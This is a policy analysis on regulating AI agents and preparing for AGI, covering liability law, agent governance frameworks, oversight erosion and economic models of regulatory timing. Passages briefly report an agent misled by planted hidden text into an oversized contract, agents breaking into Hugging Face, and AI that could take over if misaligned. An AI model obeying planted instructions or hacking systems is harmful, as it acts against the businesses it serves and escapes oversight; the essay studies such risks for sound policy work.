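People who doubt the need for new law can point to existing law's good record. In 2020, Singapore's highest court ruled on a dispute over cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate because of a fault at the exchange. No human had looked at the trades. The exchange had reversed them, and the court held that it had no right to do so. The judges applied the ordinary law of mistake, asking what the programmer had known or believed when writing the program.

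Data protection authorities have been just as firm. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that it had not discriminated unlawfully because no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch regulator rejected this and held that an organisation becomes responsible when it deploys such a system and uses its output. Authorities in France, Britain, Italy and Greece took the same view of Clearview AI, whose software collected over three billion facial images.

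Reed and colleagues conclude that the basic tools of regulation still work. For duties such as reasonable care, they suggest that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. British law already applies a version of this standard to self-driving vehicles, which must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

The glove contract shows the limits of this approach. The Singapore judges could look to the programmer's beliefs because the programs always did the same thing with the same input, but nobody at the software company decided how the agent would respond to that page. A court would probably get round this by focusing on what the supplier knew. The agent also clearly fell short of the human standard, since a competent buyer would never have seen the white text and would have phoned the office before committing to four and a half times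 the budget. But that standard does not settle which company should pay for the agent's failure.

Adapting existing law works less well for steps that have to be taken before a dispute. A court can't recover a record that nobody kept, or make a developer share its test results before the sale. It also has to wait for somebody to sue, and most firms would rather settle a £40,000 dispute. A settlement creates no precedent.

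Regulators can act earlier, but only within their powers. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, could examine how the platform X dealt with illegal AI-generated images, but not how the standalone Grok service created them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has done better with outsourcing. It requires banks to obtain disclosure, cooperation and access to data from their IT suppliers, and suppliers responded by offering contracts written for the financial sector. The FCA could treat AI agents much the same way. But most businesses that buy gloves have no equivalent regulator overseeing their purchasing software.

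The objection therefore succeeds against a general statute on who is liable for AI agents, because courts can probably decide that case by case. It is much weaker against a duty to keep records and pass on information about known failures, which would be useful even if agents never got better than they are today.

### Rules written for agents so far

Few of the rules written for agents are binding, and only some would have helped the dental chain.

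| Measure | Legal force in December 2026 | Effect on the glove contract |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Recommends human approval for high-stakes actions |
| US agent identity standards | Voluntary and unfinished | Would help trace what the agent did, and for whom |
| AI AGENT Act (US) | Bill in committee | None, as it is about consumers' agents |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Bill | None, as it is about hacking |
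| EU AI Act | Binding, with some duties delayed | Little, as the agent is probably not "high-risk" |

Singapore moved first, launching its framework for AI agents at Davos on 22 January (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The current text, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May and incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. It recommends that organisations limit in advance what an agent can reach, make named people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and train the staff who use it. It also recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments above a set amount. A dental chain that followed this advice would have caught the glove contract. Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain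 legally accountable for their agents whether or not they follow the framework.

The American standards work focuses on identity. Many agents operate with a person's password, so the records cannot show whether the person or the software acted. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began to tackle this in February 2026 with a draft project, described in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The draft drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, and in October NIST published ten design principles. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record that it cannot alter. NIST accepts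 that today's technology does not fully meet every principle, and it has not yet published its practical guide.

NIST and two US security agencies published a separate set of voluntary practices on 16 October. Its definition of a control incident, in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions, excludes cases like the glove contract. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by planted text count as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction. The definition makes sense for studying agents that depart from their orders, but a reporting law that copied it would not cover hijacked agents.

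Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is the most ambitious of the American bills. It would give consumers the right to use an AI agent of their choice on large online platforms, which would have to give it access on fair terms. The agent and its provider would owe the consumer duties like those of a trustee, including duties to follow instructions, avoid self-dealing, keep auditable records and act with the care of a prudent person. Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which could remove them from the register.

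The bill does not settle when an agent can commit its user to a contract. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill also leaves open who bears the loss when planted text misleads an agent. So even a consumer who had bought the gloves would still depend on the older law. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, the law professor Ellen Goodman (2026) raises a more basic problem with the June draft. She observes that such duties only work if agents can tell what a consumer's interests are and consumers can tell what their agents are doing, and she thinks neither condition holds yet.

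The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October, directly addresses liability, but only for hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that it would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they had reason to know what an agent could do and failed to take reasonable precautions. The bill would fit some of the summer's incidents well.

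These bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and many voters cared about AI, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shape of any legislation is still unclear.

The EU AI Act is binding law, but legislators did not write it with agents in mind. Developers of general-purpose models have to document their training and testing and give information to companies that build on the models. This helps with the knowledge problem, though the information does not cover the risks of a particular use. Organisations that use high-risk systems have to follow the developer's instructions, provide competent human oversight, keep logs and suspend the system if they have reason to think it poses a risk. Those are sensible rules for agents, but the EU has delayed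 them, and whether they apply depends on what a system is for. The same agent software might count as high-risk when it screens job applicants but not when it buys gloves. According to Mint, bots have also had to identify themselves to users since August, unless the context makes it obvious that they are bots.

### When oversight becomes a formality

Courts and regulators mostly respond to events, but some people worry that humans could gradually lose control to AI agents without any event to respond to. For example, an agent might draft decisions for an official to check. If the drafts were usually right, the official would check less carefully, and managers would then assign fewer people to checking. After a few years, nobody in the office could do the work unaided, though an official would still sign every decision. Shehu's university scheduling assistant, which went from proposing meetings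 to confirming them, is an early step of this kind. Rohde describes a chief executive who sets the strategy while an AI system carries it out through thousands of small decisions that nobody reviews. The executive keeps the title but has little real authority. Because each step is defensible by itself, people may never object.

There is little evidence for this. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers on governing agents and classed only one as empirical. Rohde's main illustration, an anonymised account of AI-supported hacking in 2025, is weak because the humans who approved each stage presumably wanted the break-ins. The Dutch benefits scandal is better evidence that officials will act on the output of a system they do not understand. But it involved a scoring system rather than an agent, so it cannot show that agents make the problem worse.

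There is more reason to think that individual reviewers stop paying attention. Reed and colleagues cite experimental work on people who rely too much on AI advice. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of an August 2026 NIST post, NIST warns that people who face constant approval requests may start to approve them by reflex, as some already do with login prompts on their phones. NIST proposes instead that people approve a "flight plan" beforehand and that software stop the agent if it strays outside the plan. For the gloves, the plan might limit the agent to £20,000 and one year, with no automatic renewal.

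Less checking is a problem only if errors are getting through or the organisation could no longer do the work itself. People don't redo a calculator's sums by hand, and an official who stops rereading near-perfect drafts may be making better use of the time.

Both of these can be tested. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take. Suppose a benefits official reviews 300 drafts a day. In the first month, the official spends 90 seconds on each draft, or seven and a half hours a day, and overrules 5% of them. A year later, the official spends ten seconds on each, or 50 minutes a day, and overrules 1%. These figures suggest that the official is reviewing less carefully, but an improvement in the agent could also explain them.

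To tell the difference, the office could slip in 100 drafts with known errors at the start and another 100 a year later, and correct them before they reach an applicant. If officials catch 80 the first time and 30 the second, their review has become a formality, regardless of any change in the agent. If they catch 80 both times, the worry is misplaced, at least for that office. To see whether staff have lost the skill itself, managers could have them decide a random sample of cases without the agent each year and compare the quality with earlier years. A government with many similar offices could introduce the agent in half of them first to see whether it causes any decline.

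## Is uncertainty about timing a reason to act or to wait?

An office can test whether its staff still check an AI agent's drafts by slipping in some bad ones, but nobody can run a similar trial to find out when AGI will arrive. In Argument C, this uncertainty is a reason to prepare, because nobody knows the date (C1), preparing too late would be worse than preparing too soon (C2), and waiting will not settle the date in time (C3). But people also commonly cite uncertainty as a reason to wait, and economists have a credible theory of when they are right to do so.

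### The volcano and the option to wait

The clearest statement of Argument C is Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord thinks everyone should take a wide range of dates for AGI seriously, because well-informed people disagree and most of them are unsure of their own forecasts. He expects some ministers to respond by picking whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who is told that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but who carries on as normal because the experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. Ministers can't wait for the experts to agree either, because the uncertainty will probably last until AGI is almost here, when only hurried, blunt measures will be left.

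The argument for waiting rests on option value, the benefit of delaying a commitment that is hard to undo. Suppose a government spends £100 million on a centre for testing today's language models, and AGI turns out to work quite differently. A government that had waited would still have the money and could build the right centre. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when firms should adopt AI, summarises the older theory behind this argument. In that theory, a firm considering an irreversible investment with an uncertain return should generally want more than a small expected profit before it commits.

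The same study cautions that not every delay is an option in this sense. For a delay to count, the firm needs a credible right to act later, a limit on its losses, and a real decision left to make. A government that waits to prepare for AGI may have none of these, because AGI could arrive before it has prepared. Waiting also builds no ability, while a pilot project costs something now but teaches the firm things it could not learn by watching others.

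Uncertainty about timing doesn't by itself favour acting or waiting. The choice depends on how long the safeguard takes to build, what the government would learn by waiting, and how much of its decision it could later undo.

### What three years of delay would cost

The inputs to this example are illustrative, not forecasts. Suppose a safeguard, such as a public body that can test advanced models and block dangerous ones, takes four years to build (L = 4). The government could decide now or wait three years (W = 3). Suppose also that AGI arrives at a constant yearly rate h, so the chance that it has not arrived after t years is exp(-ht).

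If the government starts now, it will be ready as long as AGI takes more than four years, which has a probability of exp(-4h), where h is the constant annual hazard rate for AGI's arrival. If it waits three years, AGI has to take more than seven years, which has a probability of exp(-7h). Waiting therefore raises the chance of being unprepared by exp(-4h) - exp(-7h), which is the chance that AGI arrives between year four and year seven.

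At h = 0.2, where the average wait for AGI is five years, the two probabilities are 45% and 25%, so delay adds 20 percentage points of risk. Starting now is therefore worthwhile if the harm the safeguard would prevent is more than about five times the extra cost of starting now instead of in three years, since only then does 20% of the harm exceed that cost.

| Yearly rate h | Average wait for AGI | Risk added by delay, four-year safeguard | Harm must exceed cost by a factor of | Risk added by delay, one-year safeguard |
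|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 1.7 points | 57 | 35 points |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 20 points | 5 | 37 points |
| 0.02 | 50 years | 5 points | 19 | 6 points |

Safeguards that take years to build gain most from an early start when AGI timelines are moderate, not when they are shortest. The gain peaks when AGI's arrival rate, h, is about 0.19 per year, which means an average wait of a little over five years. At h = 1, there is a 98% chance that AGI arrives within four years, before the safeguard is ready even if the government hurries. At h = 0.02, AGI will probably take more than seven years, which is enough time to finish the safeguard without hurrying.

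For someone who expects AGI within a year or so, a safeguard that takes one year to set up, such as a reporting duty that an existing regulator can enforce, is a much better choice than a new agency. Ord recommends that governments put somewhat more effort into early arrival than its probability alone would warrant, because they would be least prepared for it. The table supports this advice for measures that governments can finish quickly, but not for those that take years.

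A government that can't choose between the three rates can give each a one-third chance. Delay then adds nine percentage points of risk on average, so the harm has to be 11 times the cost to justify acting early. Ord himself gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. He means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. His estimate is equivalent to a constant rate of about 0.045 a year. At that rate, delay adds ten points of risk, and the harm has to be nine or ten times the cost.

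He reasons the same way about his own work. A book takes about five years to have much influence, so a one-in-five chance that it comes too late still leaves 80% of its expected value. He thinks people who already work on AI risk probably neglect slow projects, while the rest of the world does too little to hedge against AGI arriving early.

The model is crude, since a half-built agency might still be useful when AGI arrives and real forecasts don't have a constant rate. Assuming a constant rate also means assuming C3, because under that rate the government knows no more after three years about how much time is left than it did at the start. Waiting would look better if there were likely to be clear warning of AGI, but the warning would have to come four years ahead for a safeguard that takes four years to build.

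### What the government might learn in those years

C3 is only about the date. A government might also wait to learn what it should build, and it could learn a good deal about that in three years. Ord points out that neither large language models nor the transformer, the design behind them, existed nine years before he wrote. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, it may come from different companies and use different technology.

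The same calculation can include the option value of waiting. Suppose a safeguard designed today has a 40% chance of being the wrong one, which would waste £100 million, and that three years of waiting would reveal the right design. Suppose also that the government will eventually build the right one either way. Starting now then wastes £40 million on average and saves time only in the 60% of cases where the first design was right. At h = 0.2, the safeguard has to avoid about £330 million of harm to justify starting now. If the chance of a wrong design is 80%, that figure rises to nearly £2 billion. At h = 0.02, it is £1.2 billion even if the chance of a wrong design is only 40%.

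Option value can still matter here, even though those sums are tiny compared with the harm that people fear from AGI, because the relevant figure is the harm that the safeguard would avoid. A safeguard with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of preventing a £1 trillion loss avoids £100 million on average, which is not enough in any of these cases. Anyone who defends a particular early measure therefore has to show that it would work, and whether it would work may matter more than when AGI arrives.

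The government can also reduce the harm from a wrong guess. It could hire and train the testers this year and sign the contract for the building later. This pilot approach removes much of the conflict between acting and waiting, but only for projects the government can split up.

### Learning by doing

Waiting is informative only if something produces knowledge in the meantime, and economists who study AI disagree about what does. Some think people discover a technology's harms by using it (learning by doing), while others think the harms become known over time, however much the technology is used (learning by waiting).

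Gans (2024) models the first possibility over two periods in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. A planner chooses the share x of the economy that uses AI, between 0 and 1. Full use brings a benefit b in each period. With probability m, AI turns out to be harmful, and full use then also causes damage d, which is greater than b. The planner values the second period at a fraction q of the first. If AI is harmful, the planner finds out in the first period with probability x, so wider use makes discovery more likely.

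With b = 1, d = 4 and q = 0.9, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if m were below b/d, or 0.25. Learning changes that threshold by an amount that depends on whether the planner can reverse the decision.

If adoption is reversible, full use in the first period is worth b - md on average and reveals whether AI is harmful. In the second period, the planner keeps AI if it is safe and drops it otherwise, which adds q(1 - m)b. The total is positive as long as m is below (1 + q)b/(d + qb), which is 0.39. (The working paper has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs give a plus.) At m = 0.3, for example, trying AI is worthwhile because the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but gain 0.63 in the second.

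If adoption is irreversible, the planner can increase x later but never reduce it. The expected payoff is then

x(b - md) + q[(b - md) + m(d - b)x(1 - x)].

The last term, which contains x(1 - x), is the value of learning. It is zero when nobody uses AI, because the planner learns nothing, and also when everybody does, because the planner can no longer act on what it learns. The best choice is x = 1/2 + (b - md)/(2qm(d - b)), as long as that lies between 0 and 1 and does better than no adoption. Full adoption is now optimal only up to m = 0.15. At m = 0.2 the best share is about 0.69, and above roughly m = 0.29 the planner should not adopt AI.

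Irreversibility therefore makes an optimistic planner more cautious. But a mildly pessimistic one, with m between 0.25 and 0.29, should still adopt some AI to learn about it.

With the same payoffs and m = 0.2, the best plan is worth 0.92 if the planner can reverse it and 0.43 if not. A government could justify spending up to the difference, about half the benefit of a full period of AI use, to keep its plan reversible. It might keep some staff who can do the work without AI, or refuse contracts that it can't end.

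Preparation also helps by reducing the damage. If d falls from 4 to 2, full irreversible adoption becomes optimal up to m = 0.34 instead of 0.15. Gans suggests spending on social security, cybersecurity and tools against misinformation. He also notes that learning is worth less when there is less damage for it to prevent. A well-prepared society therefore has less reason to speed up adoption just to learn about the harm.

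### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a much more cautious conclusion, mostly because they assume the other kind of learning. In their model, a new technology grows faster than the old one and can spread to every sector of the economy, but it may cause a disaster. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe, however few sectors are using it. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that adopted the new technology can't switch back to the old one.

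Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average, and half the sectors using the technology cannot then stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has fallen only to about 8%. Adoption should therefore be slow at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

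A better technology should spread more slowly, in part because the damage it can do grows with its power. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, where a few years' delay makes little difference. Companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on the free market by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date, while other sectors use it freely.

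The true values of the inputs behind the 40- and 60-year figures are hardly known, so the figures are not advice about AI. The assumption about learning is also doubtful, and the economists themselves say that early adoption might help people learn. The security incidents of summer 2026 suggest that learning from use and learning without wider use both matter. People had to run the agents to discover how they behaved. But Anthropic changed its view of the cause two months later, after rerunning old transcripts, which didn't require wider use of the models.

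### A speed limit that moves

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning together in *Technology Speed Limits*. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale it back down. The company may gain more than the rest of society if the technology is good, or suffer less if it is bad, so it tends to scale up too fast. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company has learned or how much its incentives differ from society's.

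Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up in each period and changes as new evidence arrives. For example, a financial regulator might let banks use AI agents for up to 5% of their payments in the first year. If errors stayed rare, the regulator would raise the cap to 15% in the second year. Otherwise it would keep the cap at 5%, and in either case a bank could stay below the cap.

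Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives a better worst-case guarantee than a speed limit, whatever the company has learned and however biased it is. Roughly, a company that prefers speed will go slower than the limit only if it has a strong reason to, and society then benefits from the caution too. They also prove that the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator never has a reason to abandon partway through.

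A slower pace also gives people time to reduce the danger. In an extension of the model, a harmful technology can become safe as researchers find fixes and governments build institutions, though this gets harder as the technology spreads. Waiting then has value even if nobody learns anything.

This work doesn't support every call to slow down. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter, which asked for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, now looks premature. They argue that stronger models had not caused significant harm, while building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in early June 2026, shortly before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in weakens the claim about harm but does little to justify the letter, since a six-month pause in 2023 would have ended long before those agents existed.

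They leave open where the cap should be, who should set it and how anyone would enforce it. These gaps are serious because a cap that follows the evidence needs somebody to collect it. If a competent monitoring body takes four years to build, work on it has to start at least four years before the cap is needed.

### What carries over to AGI

These economic models are about how quickly to adopt a technology that already exists. None of them contains a date for AGI, and they can't show whether a government should prepare for it in 2026 or 2029. But their two main lessons, about the source of learning and about reversibility, still apply.

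Learning by doing favours speed only if people can survive the first mistake and correct it. That is a reasonable assumption for an agent that orders office supplies, but much less so for an AI that designs its own successors. Even if a hospital can stop using a model, the knowledge of how to train it may be permanent. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), assumes that research can't be undone: "once we have learnt to build bombs, we will always know how to."

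A government learns what a rule does largely by trying it, so a rule that it can easily repeal may be worth trying even if its benefits are somewhat uncertain. A treaty or a new agency is harder to undo, so it needs better evidence.

### Are the probabilities worth anything?

This arithmetic uses probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, deny that anyone has good ones for AI catastrophe. They argue that a sound estimate requires either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker, and that AI catastrophe has neither. The published figures are personal judgements and often differ by orders of magnitude.

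They also describe some risks as speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They count catastrophic misalignment as speculative too, but not nuclear war, because more observation is unlikely to settle whether a nuclear war will happen. They also object on political grounds that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

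*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, points out that forecasts of nuclear war vary a lot too. The middle half of forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of one before 2050 between 16% and 40%, and two teams of skilled forecasters once disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. Narayanan and Kapoor also take seriously the possibility that AI will erode social trust, though nobody has a precise model of that either.

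The AI Futures Project's main example is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the virus. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections and expected a global disaster. "Base-raters" thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because the world seldom changes that fast. Cowen noted that thinking like a base-rater is often more reliable than trusting experts, but this time it failed. The group concludes that governments should have acted on their best guess and should do the same with AI.

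A single case chosen in hindsight can't show how often such warnings come true. The group anticipates this objection and mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing. It says it doesn't want governments to act on every alarm, only to stop treating deep uncertainty as proof of safety. That claim is surely right, but modest. The growthers also had better evidence than anyone has about AI catastrophe, because there had been pandemics before and anyone could plot the number of cases. People can plot the capabilities of AI models in the same way, but they have no trend in AI catastrophes to extrapolate.

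COVID-19 is therefore a good argument against ignoring a risk just because there is no agreed probability, but it doesn't establish what the probability is. That may not matter much for measures that impose little burden, such as incident reporting, transparency rules and whistleblower protection, which Narayanan and Kapoor and the forecasters they disagree with already support. It matters a great deal for a measure whose burden would be justified at a 20% risk but not at 0.2%.

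### Preparing without a forecast

Argument C might avoid the dispute if it used no probabilities, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests an approach close to this. Governments would prepare for AGI as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing how likely the event is. They would look for plausible scenarios that would have large consequences and lack adequate preparation. This approach still requires a rough judgement of probability, because calling a scenario plausible involves one.

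A rule that ignored probabilities entirely would have absurd results. One such rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose worst mistake is smallest. Suppose that starting the four-year safeguard now costs an extra £1 million and would avoid harm worth £H million. If the government starts and AGI doesn't arrive between years four and seven, it has wasted £1 million. If it waits and AGI does arrive then, it is £(H - 1) million worse off than if it had started. Under the rule, it should therefore start whenever H is more than 2. Because the rule ignores how likely AGI is, a government that followed it consistently would also have to pay for safeguards against any other disaster somebody could describe, such as an invasion from space, and would run out of money.

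Argument C does better with a range. If AGI's yearly chance of arriving is anywhere from 0.006 (an average wait of about 167 years) to 1, starting the four-year safeguard immediately is worthwhile when the harm avoided is more than 57 times the extra cost. That range includes the survey median of 2116 for the full automation of labour. The argument therefore needs a lower limit on the yearly chance, but not a best guess. If that chance could be as low as one in a thousand, the harm has to be about 335 times the cost.

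The lower limit is a personal judgement too, as Narayanan and Kapoor could object, but refusing to prepare relies on a judgement of the same kind. Suppose a minister accepts that the harm the four-year safeguard would avoid is 100 times its extra cost, but still turns it down. That decision makes sense only if the yearly chance of AGI is below about one in 300, or if AGI is so close that the safeguard would almost certainly be late. The minister may have good reasons to believe one of these, but the fact that nobody knows when AGI will arrive doesn't support either.

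### When the costs really are lopsided

The popular defence of C2 is that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes this argument by comparing two arrival dates. If transformative AI comes in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it doesn't come until 2050, governments that began in the 2020s will merely have acquired experts, testing facilities and monitoring earlier than they needed to.

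The AI Futures Project adds that people often blame earlier generations for leaving things too late, as with climate change, the US federal debt, antibiotic resistance and housing shortages in big cities. If AGI were 50 years away, people in the 2070s might say the same about AI. These examples show that slow problems can be worth early attention, but they are a biased sample, because people remember the preparations they needed but lacked and soon forget the ones that turned out to be unnecessary.

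The review also gives the case against precaution. Money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on present problems, and nobody can count the inventions that excessive caution prevented. Its sharpest criticism is that the asymmetry can justify almost any level of precaution, because supporters of each additional measure can point to the same possible catastrophe.

That criticism is fair if the asymmetry is supposed to follow from uncertainty about AGI, because it actually depends on the measure. In the 2050 example, acting too soon looks much less harmful than acting too late because experts and testing facilities would be useful in the meantime. If the government had instead halted the training of new models for ten years, people would have lost a decade of better medicine and cheaper services, and the harm from acting too soon would no longer be small. C2 may therefore be true of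 a testing body but false of a long halt, given the same beliefs about AGI.

Uncertainty about the date can even lead people to speed up AI development. In the LessWrong discussion of Ord's essay *broad timelines*, one reader expected work aimed at short timelines to do little harm if AGI came late. Another was sceptical and gave Anthropic as an example. In this reader's view, such companies reason that AGI might come soon, decide they should be at the forefront to make it safe, and then push the forefront forward. A government could also reason that AGI might come soon, but conclude that it should slow those companies down. The government and the companies would disagree about whether having a careful company in the lead makes AGI safer, and better forecasts of the date would not settle that disagreement.

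## Is it too early to regulate?

People often say it is too early to regulate AI. They can mean that the rules will fit the wrong technology, that compliance will cost too much, that disputed forecasts can't justify limits on freedom, or that early rules are hard to undo. Some of these objections are strong against a licence or a ban but barely apply to a reporting requirement. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, have made versions of all four, but they still want governments to do a good deal now.

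### Planning for electricity too soon

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they don't plan for AI far beyond the kind they foresee. They compare this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. Paul Ohm, who reviewed their work for the online law journal Jotwell in June 2026, concludes that anything governments do now to prevent a catastrophe from superintelligence would aim at the wrong target. He adds that this is an argument only against aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and not against laws on the harms of present AI or of the stronger models that will soon follow.

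Forecasters have a poor record on AI's social effects. In 2021, before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo published predictions running to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate but say that those about society mostly got even the direction wrong, which Kokotajlo has conceded. Most observers failed to foresee how common AI companions would become, while the AI-driven election manipulation that many predicted had not appeared by September 2025. If that pattern holds, early rules should depend on what models can do, which some people predict fairly well, rather than on guesses about how society will change.

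People who expect AGI soon can also think it is too early to regulate. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, thinks human-level AI is some years away and superintelligence some years after that. He expects rules for superintelligence written today to target the wrong things, because nobody yet knows how such systems would work or what risks they would pose. He wants governments instead to protect their ability to decide well later, by softening job losses, spreading access to AI between countries and hiring officials who understand it. He acknowledges that this argument doesn't apply if AI goes from human level to superintelligence very fast. The AI Futures Project expects that it will, and on its view the calm period in which Leicht wants governments to write the rules might last only months.

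The objection is much weaker against creating institutions than against writing detailed rules. Britain appointed its first factory inspectors in 1833 to enforce limits on child labour in textile mills. They couldn't have written sensible rules for electric machinery, but when it arrived, an inspectorate already existed to deal with it.

### How the EU AI Act aged

The EU AI Act is the best available test of early regulation, because its drafters started before ChatGPT existed. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use. Software for ranking job applicants counted as high-risk and carried strict duties, while a spam filter carried almost none. This works for a product with one purpose but badly for a language model that can rank applicants, write code and answer medical questions, and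 the draft had no separate rules for such general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the proposal, while legislators were still negotiating, so they were able to add a chapter on general-purpose models before reaching agreement in December 2023.

The objection was therefore right about the 2021 draft. But the late addition took effect on time, while the duties at the centre of the original plan have been delayed.

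| Part of the Act | In the 2021 draft? | First planned start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | Yes | February 2025 | Applies |
| Duties for general-purpose models | No | August 2025 | Applies, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | Yes | August 2026 | Applies |
| High-risk systems sold on their own, such as recruitment software | Yes | August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
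| High-risk systems inside products, such as medical devices | Yes | August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | No | December 2026 | Applies |

The new dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and to member states that were late in naming the authorities and testing bodies the Act relies on. The technology had little to do with the postponement. The Commission wanted the duties to start once standards were available. The legislators preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but don't guarantee that the standards will be ready.

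So the high-risk rules were premature, but for a more ordinary reason than the electricity comparison suggests. Their deadlines came before the necessary standards and authorities were in place. More than six and a half years will pass between the proposal and the first high-risk duties. This supports a long lead time (premise A3) more than it supports waiting, because a legislature that started in 2024 would also have needed those standards and authorities.

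Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt the categories themselves. Risk can vary more within a field such as hiring than between fields. One hiring tool rejects applicants, while another only turns scanned CVs into text. The Act partly allows for this by exempting systems that do only narrow or procedural tasks in a high-risk field. In 2025 the Commission proposed that developers who claim the exemption should no longer have to register their systems, but the legislators kept registration, so regulators can still see who is claiming it. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment delayed the problem without fixing it.

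### What compliance costs

According to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend between €216,000 and €319,000 on compliance for one product in its first year, or roughly €4,300 to €6,400 per employee. If a company with 5,000 employees spent ten times as much on one product, it would still pay only a tenth as much per employee. Compliance with most regulation favours large firms in this way.

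Any such estimate depends on what it includes. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes a dispute over quality management systems, a company's formal procedures for controlling how it designs and tests its products. Setting one up costs hundreds of thousands of euros. Ben Mueller, a policy analyst critical of the Act, counted that cost, while Commission staff thought it "misleading" to do so because most companies that make AI systems already have one. Each could be right about different companies, since a manufacturer of heart monitors will have such a system but a three-year-old recruitment startup may not.

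Later figures come mostly from industry. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article hostile to the Act, cites a German AI Association estimate of €300,000 a year, most of it for certification. The Commission expects the amendment to save between €297 million and €433 million, but it did no full impact assessment. All of these numbers are estimates, because the high-risk duties have never applied and nobody can yet know what complying with them costs.

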